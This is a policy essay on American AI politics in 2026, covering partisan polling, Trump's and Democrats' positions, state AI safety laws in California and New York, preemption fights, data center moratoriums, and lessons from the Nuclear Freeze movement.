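YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a party gap, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. The interviews took place between September 18 and 21, 2026, within a week of President Trump calling the danger a hoax, so some of the 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans may have been a temporary reaction. The question differed from the one about extinction, so the two results don't form a single trend.

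The division over extinction arose because liberals became more worried while conservatives hardly changed. Trump therefore doesn't seem to have talked many conservatives out of their fear, but his opposition may have kept their concern from rising as much as liberals' did.

Democrats are now more skeptical than Republicans that the government can regulate AI, a reversal of the parties' earlier positions. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the share of each party, including independents who lean toward it, with little or no confidence in the government to do so.

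| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The change in views of government is easy to explain, since Trump replaced Joe Biden between the surveys and people trust a government run by their own party. The smaller change in views of companies is more worrying for anyone who wants AI to stay out of party politics. Supporters of both parties distrusted AI companies almost equally until the companies' leaders became friendly with a Republican White House. More than half of Republicans still doubted the companies after that.

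Agreement on basic demands remains very broad. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 91% said it was important for the country to set guardrails for AI. Even if Republicans were 30% of the sample and the other 9% were all Republicans, 70% of Republicans would have said so. Voters in the two parties differ much more in how alarmed they are than in whether they want rules.

### Trump and the conservatives who want limits

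Trump's statements on AI changed during the fall of 2026. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. Hashim and colleagues reported that he also denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that week and said it pleased only China.

On October 4, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* reported that he said in early November "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* quoted him telling foreign leaders on November 19 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

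He had moved from denying the danger to acknowledging it, without committing to any rule. A task force announced a month before an election may also have given worried voters a reason to wait, as the Dutch government's delay over reactors did. Republicans who take their cues from Trump now get a mixed message, which Zaller's theory predicts will divide the parties less than steady ridicule would.

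Other Republicans had already departed from Trump's position. Senator Susan Collins of Maine, who was in a tight race like Rogers, called for balancing AI's promise against its risks. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee that handles much technology law, supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue", Hashim and Irwin reported. In Colorado, a political committee funded by Trump attacked a Democrat for supporting data centers.

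Populist conservatives have their own reasons for wanting limits on AI. Steve Bannon distrusts the industry's power, and his opposition to it has put him on the same side as Bernie Sanders. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) counts their alliance among the backlash's "strange bedfellows". Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has also made attacks on AI and large technology companies part of his politics.

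Many religious conservatives object to machines that imitate or replace people, whom they believe God made in his own image. In May 2025, the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez told Trump in a letter that they supported useful AI but opposed building machines smarter than people that nobody could control. Conservative churchgoers may find that argument easier to accept from a pastor than from a researcher in Berkeley.

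These conservatives matter because they give Republican voters cues from their own side. But they have had to compete with the president, his technology advisers and wealthy donors who favor rapid development. Republican candidates in safe seats have had more to fear from Trump than from a Democrat, so their incentives have differed from those of candidates in close races.

### Democrats without an agreed plan

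Democrats disagreed about AI well before they won Congress. Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025) describes one side that wanted the party to embrace AI to beat China and gain data center jobs, and another that preferred a populist campaign for workers and against technology billionaires. The following month, advocacy groups complained to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, that the heads of his new AI commission had close ties to the industry (Axios, *Inside Democrats' AI division*, 2026).

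By May, five prominent progressives were openly challenging data centers and the AI industry's political money. Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026) put Sanders, an independent who works with the Democrats, at the center of the group. He proposed halting data center construction, and he also wanted to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI and to cooperate with China on AI safety. According to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), House Democrats were divided between those negotiating modest rules with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping ones.

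In August, Sanders called on the heads of AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". A reporter asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they agreed, and only one answered directly, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). A politician who thinks today's AI is controllable could have agreed without asking anyone to stop their current work. The others may have been avoiding a fight with donors or Sanders's supporters more than a question about technology.

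The Democratic Party still had no stated position on AI three months before the midterms. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) called this a failure of leadership, but acknowledged that parties don't usually write new platforms for midterms. Democrats can work together when the goal is specific. New York's data center moratorium came from an alliance between Governor Kathy Hochul and a progressive state senator, Kristen Gonzalez, although Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that they had yet to reconcile their wider approaches to AI.

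Some Democratic strategists think their party is wasting an obvious advantage. For *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, Winsor (2026) interviewed five, who all wanted a more aggressive campaign against the industry. They blamed the party's caution on money, timid leaders and short-term thinking. Winsor cites a poll of battleground areas in which 62% of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the effects of large technology companies, social media and AI. The strategists warned that Hawley or another Republican could claim the issue first.

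Dave Vorland of the Chamber of Progress, a center-left group, draws the opposite lesson. He argues that Democrats' hostility to technology companies had already cost them working-class voters, according to Saunders's summary in *AIPolitics 18*. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Vorland's group is aligned with the technology industry and one of Winsor's strategists had advised Alex Bores's campaign.

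El-Sayed went further than most of his party by proposing a ban on superintelligent AI. "We need to act yesterday," he told The New Republic, in *The TNR Blue Book*. His victory shows that a candidate can propose such a ban and still win a competitive state in a good year for Democrats, but not that voters chose him because of it, especially as his opponent also wanted a slowdown.

El-Sayed will join a party divided over AI. Irwin and colleagues describe progressives who favor moratoriums and taxes to protect workers, and business-friendly Democrats who prefer to slow advanced AI rather than ban it. A third group wants to begin with popular measures such as disclosure rules, and a fourth has adopted the safety groups' demands for independent audits and limits on chip exports. A party insider told them there was no plan, only "various tribes warring in the dark". This could help El-Sayed,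 because party leaders have not yet ruled out a ban.

### Whether safety groups should choose a party

Safety groups have mostly tried to work with both parties, and Public First supported candidates from each in 2026. The practical case for this is strong, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto bills until January 2029 unless two-thirds of each house votes to override him. Waiting for Democrats to control the presidency and both houses of Congress is risky, since they did so for only six of the 46 years between January 1981 and January 2027.

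A law that only one party supports is also easier for the other to repeal. Merkel's government weakened Germany's nuclear phase-out within eight years, and she changed her mind only after a nuclear accident. As with climate change, Republicans who now want AI guardrails might stop wanting them if guardrails became a Democratic cause.

One argument for a party taking up AI safety is that politicians risk little by agreeing with everyone. A senator can endorse guardrails for years without voting for any. Protest alone doesn't solve this. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* concludes that even large protests and a critical public were not enough to change nuclear policy in Western Europe. A party can put a bill on the agenda, pressure its own members to vote for it and take the blame if it fails. Worried voters would also know whom to support. In 2026, many worried Americans trusted neither party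 on AI. Gun rights groups became more powerful once they had a reliable party ally.

AI safety advocates have a particular reason to take the bipartisan approach, which is that they may have little time. In Germany, 27 years passed between the occupation of a nuclear building site and the law phasing out nuclear power, while some advocates fear that AI could kill everyone by 2030. They need laws that the politicians now in office will pass. Unions and residents' groups expect to be fighting over jobs and land for decades, so it is more practical for them to spend years changing one party.

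Safety groups don't have to treat both parties alike to keep AI from becoming one party's issue. They could support whichever candidate goes furthest on AI safety in each race, including in primaries, and make the parties compete as they did over pollution in 1970. The Greens put that kind of pressure on the Social Democrats by taking their voters. But few Americans vote on AI yet, so for now the pressure would come mainly from money.

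Safety groups may not get to decide whether AI becomes a party issue. Their community leans heavily to the left, and Republicans have reason to doubt its neutrality. Republican voters will take their next cues on AI from the party's 2028 presidential primary, in which Trump cannot run. A candidate such as Hawley could campaign for limits on AI without having to defeat Trump, who called its dangers a hoax.

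## How public pressure becomes law, or fails to

Supporters of limits on AI have to get a bill through committees, the House, the Senate and the president's office, and then defend it in court, while opponents need to stop it only once. If a bill had a 70% chance at each of those five stages, its chance of surviving them all would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The stages aren't independent, because an election that changes one house usually changes the other, but opponents still have the advantage.

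### What can go wrong after a cause wins attention

Companies also have an advantage in shaping the details of a law, whose effect depends on definitions, dates and size limits. Voters who want guardrails on AI will seldom notice when a committee raises the revenue threshold above which companies must comply, but companies near the threshold will. A legislator can therefore offer the public a bill with a strong title while giving the industry the wording it wants.

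Officials may also calm people with a study commission, a task force or a nonbinding resolution. These let officials respond before they have decided anything, though a commission's report can lead to a law.

Public attention may then fade. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, only experts are alarmed. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that someone can fix the problem. In the third, people learn what the solution would cost and who would pay. In the fourth they lose interest, and in the fifth the issue gets only occasional bursts of attention. AI in late 2026 looked like the second stage, except that few Americans were confident that anyone would fix the problem.

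A cause keeps some of its gains after the public loses interest. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) examined 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or closed a federal organization. In the policy areas where comparison was possible, activity was on average 66% greater after the peak decade than before it. A new agency has staff, a budget and people who depend on it, so it tends to outlast the excitement that produced it. Peters and Hogwood acknowledge that reorganizing an agency can leave its policies unchanged, so their figure measures government activity rather than results.

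The sociologist David Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that mass movements decline when political institutions appear able to manage a problem, whether or not they have solved it, and not simply because the public gets tired. Downs's account implies that campaigners should hurry. If Meyer is right, they should also worry about half-measures that reassure the public.

### Whether protest needs allies and favorable opinion

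In *Social protest and policy change* (2004), the sociologist Marco Giugni compared ecology, antinuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland, using data from 1975 to 1995. He tested whether protest changes policy directly, changes it indirectly by first shifting public opinion or winning political allies, or changes it only when allies and favorable public opinion are both present. He measured policy by government spending on the environment and defense, and by nuclear power production.

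The third explanation did best. The table shows whether Giugni found an effect on policy when protest coincided with both allies and favorable opinion.

| Movement | United States | Italy | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecology | Yes | No data | Yes |
| Antinuclear | Weak | No data | No |
| Peace | No | No | No data |

Environmental protection was the easiest policy to change, since few people openly oppose it and a national government can act alone. Defense was the hardest, because it concerns the state's central interests and depends on what other countries do. If the pattern holds for AI, data center campaigns should change policy more easily than campaigns to slow development of the most advanced systems, which governments increasingly treat as a matter of national security and competition with China.

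Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, tested the idea again with a different method. For 30 periods of high or low protest, they recorded whether public opinion was favorable, whether the movement had allies, and whether policy later changed. They concluded that protest never changed policy alone. But in two periods in one of their tables, Switzerland in 1985–86 and the United States in 1987–90, ecology movements protested with neither allies nor favorable opinion, and policy still changed. When they compared countries instead of movements, they changed the cutoffs, and both periods then counted as having favorable opinion.

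The studies' test for allies is also demanding. The Democrats' 57% of House seats in 1981–83 did not count as having allies, and by the same calculation neither would the 261 seats, or 60%, that they appeared to have won in November 2026. These studies give good reason to doubt that protest is enough, but they don't show how many seats or how much public support would be.

### The rise of the Nuclear Freeze

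The campaign to freeze the nuclear arms race tested these limits more fully than any other American movement of the period. In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, spoke to a meeting of peace groups. Many of them wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons whether or not the Soviet Union did. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree to stop if the groups asked the Soviet Union to stop too.

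In April 1980 Forsberg's institute and three peace groups published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It let people support restraint without asking their own side to go first, as did the conditional AI pause that protesters demanded in San Francisco in 2026.

The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, describes the freeze campaign's plan to win over peace groups, then major organizations, then middle America, before entering electoral politics. Local enthusiasts didn't wait and put the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980, where it won in 59 of 62 towns. Many of the towns that backed it also voted for Ronald Reagan, who won the presidency the same day. The organizers later turned down office space offered by East Coast peace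 groups and put their headquarters in St. Louis because they wanted a mainstream movement.

Reagan's first year in office helped the nuclear freeze movement more than its own pamphlets did. His administration expanded the nuclear arsenal while officials talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. In a September 1981 Gallup poll, 70% of Americans thought nuclear war was a real possibility, according to the Arms Control Association's *Freeze! The Grassroots Movement to Halt the Arms Race*.

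In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze on nuclear weapons. On June 12, nearly a million people rallied for a freeze in New York, in what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. That fall, about a third of the US electorate could vote on freeze referendums. The freeze won in nine of ten states and in all but three of the cities and counties that voted. Polls in 1982 and 1983 found about 72% in favor and 20% against.

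Support was broader than involvement, as it is with AI. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* cites a Newsweek poll from spring 1982 in which 60% favored a nuclear freeze but 43% had not heard of the campaign for one.

### How the White House and Congress responded

White House staff took the Freeze seriously as a threat to Reagan's weapons program and his reelection. One aide warned against deriding its supporters, whose beliefs might have strong moral roots. Another argued that the administration would not succeed "in co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement" unless it adopted "freeze language". In April 1982 Reagan told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you," but in November he said that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, though the FBI had found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it.

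The nuclear freeze movement nearly or partly won several fights in Congress. In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with one supporting negotiated reductions (Voteview, *97th Congress > House > Vote 590*). That December, Congress held up money to produce the MX, a missile that could carry ten warheads. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, called this the first successful rebellion against a major American weapons program. The votes did not cancel the missile, however.

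The House finally passed a freeze resolution on May 4, 1983, by 278 to 149 (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*), after 42 hours of debate over six days (Mackay, *The nuclear freeze resolution*). But the resolution was not binding. Reagan's supporters had also added a clause that would end any freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time (NZPA-Reuter, *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*). Reagan rejected even this version in a statement the next day (Reagan Library, 1983).

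Less than three weeks after voting for a nuclear freeze in early May, the same House backed the recommendations of the Scowcroft Commission, a presidential panel on nuclear forces that wanted to deploy 100 MX missiles. In a second statement, Reagan thanked members of both parties for the vote (Reagan Library, 1983).

The Republican-majority Senate defeated the nuclear freeze. The Democrats put a freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won 49 states that November and never negotiated one. Press coverage had already fallen sharply after 1983. In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with an older disarmament group to form what is now Peace Action.

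### Whether the Freeze failed

Meyer argued in a 1990 book that political elites absorbed the freeze movement. Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, accepts that account, and the votes of May 1983 fit it well. Maar argues that the freeze did not decide the 1984 election because politicians used its popularity to win votes and then diluted the resolution, and because Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles, which offered frightened voters a different way to feel safe.

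Wittner reads the same history as a victory. Reagan began saying in 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the fall of 1983, with protests spreading in America and Europe, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, met leaders of the Western peace movement and credited antiwar groups with influencing his thinking. By the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals.

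Concessions that officials make for show can also become real. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel new medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union gave up its own. Many observers thought he expected a refusal, but six years later he and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating that whole class of missile. Richard Burt of the State Department told an activist that the idea for the offer had come from protesters' banners, according to the History News Network. The banners belonged to European protesters rather than to the Freeze.

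Historians disagree partly because some focus on Reagan and others on the nuclear freeze movement. Peterson (2011) complains in *Peace through strength* that historians of Reagan mostly neglect the movement, while its former members dominate the writing about it. Reagan's admirers argue that he had always hated nuclear weapons and did not need protesters to persuade him.

The documents are strong evidence that the movement changed what the White House said and how much it wanted to be seen negotiating. They are weaker evidence that the movement caused the treaties, which came after it had shrunk and a very unusual Soviet leader had taken office. Giugni's statistics don't settle whether it did. He measured defense spending, which a treaty may barely affect, and the follow-up study counted 1981–83 as a period without favorable opinion despite 72% support for the freeze.

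Meyer's later account combines the two readings. Protest pushed governments toward arms control, and arms control then made protest seem less necessary. His best example is the 1963 treaty that ended American and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere. It removed the fallout that had frightened parents, but testing continued underground and the number of tests rose. An AI law could work the same way if it made data centers pay for their own power but did not regulate what companies trained in them.

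### California and New York

Meyer also argues that experts usually appeal to the public after they have lost an argument among insiders. AI safety advocates lost an important one in California over SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode AI. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

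OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. That August, legislators dropped a proposed state agency for advanced AI and the criminal penalty for lying about safety plans. They also limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. Both houses passed the weaker version, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

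Public opinion gave Newsom little guidance. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that between 59% and 70% of Californians supported the bill. The state's Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it differently and found 28% support. The size of this gap suggests that few people had a view of the bill itself. Actors' unions and some Hollywood stars supported it, but the main contest was between safety groups and AI companies, and Newsom could veto it without much fear of voters.

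He then asked a group of academics to recommend an alternative, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53. The new law makes the largest developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who warn of danger. It has nothing comparable to SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm, and legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before passing it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by the strictest rules. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Expert lobbying did more than public pressure to produce SB 53, and the experts succeeded by asking for less than SB 1047 would have required.

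New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote it with support from safety groups, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. As passed, it barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to change it. She signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, drop the ban on unsafe releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

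New York did keep one stricter rule, a 72-hour deadline for companies to report safety incidents. California allows 15 days for incidents that pose no immediate danger. The shorter deadline helps officials who have to respond, but both laws mostly require companies to tell the state what they are doing rather than limit what they do.

### The fight over state laws

AI companies next responded to state laws by seeking preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the AI provision.

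That reversal is the clearest case of a broad coalition beating the industry in Congress. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups and musicians objected to the provision. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a compromise but abandoned it over protections for children and performers. Ordinary voters had probably heard little about it. The coalition succeeded because it gave Republicans their own reasons to object, and because it only had to block the provision.

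Republican leaders tried again that fall to put preemption in the annual defense bill and failed. President Trump then issued his December 2025 order against state AI laws. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so the administration has to persuade a court or get help from Congress. Trump also asked for a preemption bill, but he told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety or most state rules on data centers, the two subjects on which voters were easiest to organize.

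### Moratoriums on data centers

Public pressure has helped data center bills far more than bills on AI model safety. Residents' groups gave legislators a local reason to act, and New York passed its statewide moratorium within about a year of the first large wave of campaigns. But Maine's governor vetoed a similar bill, and the national moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed did not advance.

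The midterms made more state moratoriums likely. Opponents of development won almost all the local ballot measures, and Texas elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for an immediate moratorium. Hashim reported that Goldman Sachs had forecast to investors short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US capacity, though a one-year moratorium may only delay a building. The technology columnist Casey Newton warned that AI companies could move data centers to other states or countries, "or even into space", according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

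### The bills in Congress in late 2026

Members of Congress made many AI proposals in the weeks before the midterms. The table lists those that Hashim and Irwin described in most detail.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | National rules for the most advanced models, overriding some state laws |
| Planned House bill | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) | A federal agency to set standards, and an emergency switch to shut models down |
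| Senate framework | Maria Cantwell (Democrat) | "Constant oversight" of advanced models by government and independent experts |
| Liability bill | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Legal liability |
| Jobs plan | Ruben Gallego (Democrat) | Public service jobs for people whom AI puts out of work |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | A ban on superintelligence |

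The first three are mainly matters of expert lobbying. Few voters have asked for a standard-setting agency, but safety groups have pressed for independent oversight for years, and Dario Amodei's November proposals also relied on it. Gallego's plan addresses a fear that pollsters hear constantly. The proposed superintelligence ban began with safety advocates, but it is simple enough to fit on a placard, which gives it some of the Freeze's appeal.

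Preemption was the main obstacle to a deal. Many Democrats rejected the FRONTIER Act because it would override state laws, and Beyer and Jacobs disliked it for the same reason. Party leaders also resented Trahan for proposing it without them. Cantwell's framework didn't mention preemption, and Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who opposes most AI regulation, replied that there would be no compromise until she got "serious about preemption". The Republican Senate leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were also working on a bill, but they seemed far from agreement.

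Each side has a reasonable case. A company that has to follow 50 different laws may spend more on lawyers than on safety, and a model trained in one state can do harm in all of them. But states had passed the only American laws written for the most powerful models. If Congress replaced those laws with a weak federal one, the public could have less protection than before.

### Delay in Europe and a lawsuit in California

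Companies can keep fighting a law after it passes, as they did in the European Union. The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, but its rules were phased in. Those for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. In 2026 European governments and the European Parliament accepted a delay.

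Officials had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. More than a hundred civil society groups objected that the Commission was weakening people's rights to please the industry. The groups had no building site or ballot measure to rally people around, and a change of date is not very newsworthy. The delay did not cover the main duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

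American campaigners have also tried the courts. On November 12, 2026, nine days after the midterms, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, the Claims Journal reported. They argued that the companies were violating California's laws against unfair business practices, and cited warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

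A lawsuit doesn't require a legislative majority or a governor's signature, and it can force companies to hand over documents. But since 2004, private plaintiffs using California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, and a future catastrophe has not yet caused such a loss. The California Supreme Court has let some organizations count what they spent responding to a practice, so the nonprofits may be able to meet this requirement. They would still have to persuade a judge to halt an industry when neither Congress nor the state legislature has done so.

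Even an unsuccessful case might uncover useful evidence, and courts have regulated technology when Congress would not. Newton pointed out that Congress never passed meaningful rules for social media after 2016, which left most of the regulation to judges and juries. The court process took about a decade, and AI is developing much faster.

### What Democrats can do while Trump holds the veto

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. In *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, Hendrix (2026) noted that they promised action on AI and data centers in their victory speeches. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argued that voters had backed guardrails and that Democrats had to deliver them before 2028.

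Trump can veto whatever Democrats pass, as *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) points out. On Hashim's early count, Democrats could have 56 senators and 261 representatives. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Winning over four Republican senators is plausible after a Republican defeat, but getting 11 would require a revolt against the president.

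The day after the election, Hashim predicted that a bill tougher than the FRONTIER Act would pass in early 2027 and require testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thought Trump might sign it because Trump hates losing and AI companies were softening their opposition. Two weeks later, Trump told foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation. He has changed his position on AI before, so the forecast could still come true, but it depends heavily on whether he does so again. Smith (2026) was more cautious in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expecting the mix of state laws to survive even if Congress adopted a federal standard.

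Congress has several powers that don't depend on Trump's signature, including the power to block presidential nominees and conduct investigations (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). A committee could subpoena a company's records of safety incidents and question its executives in public. Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas Democrats would issue. Hearings can't make a company change its product, but they can keep an issue in the news and may produce evidence for state prosecutors and private lawsuits.

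Spending bills give Democrats more leverage because the government needs the money to operate. Democrats could attach AI rules to one and make Trump choose between signing it and risking a shutdown. But voters might blame Democrats for the shutdown, and party leaders would have to put AI ahead of health care or whatever else they could demand in the same negotiation. Leaders usually don't do that for an issue that few people put first.

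Democrats' surest power is to withhold the votes Congress needs to override state AI laws before 2029. As long as they do, California and New York can keep writing rules that companies have to follow. The industry therefore has a reason to offer something in exchange for those votes, and Democrats will have to judge whether the offer is worth taking. If Congress made California's reporting deadline the national rule, for example, New York would lose its stricter one.
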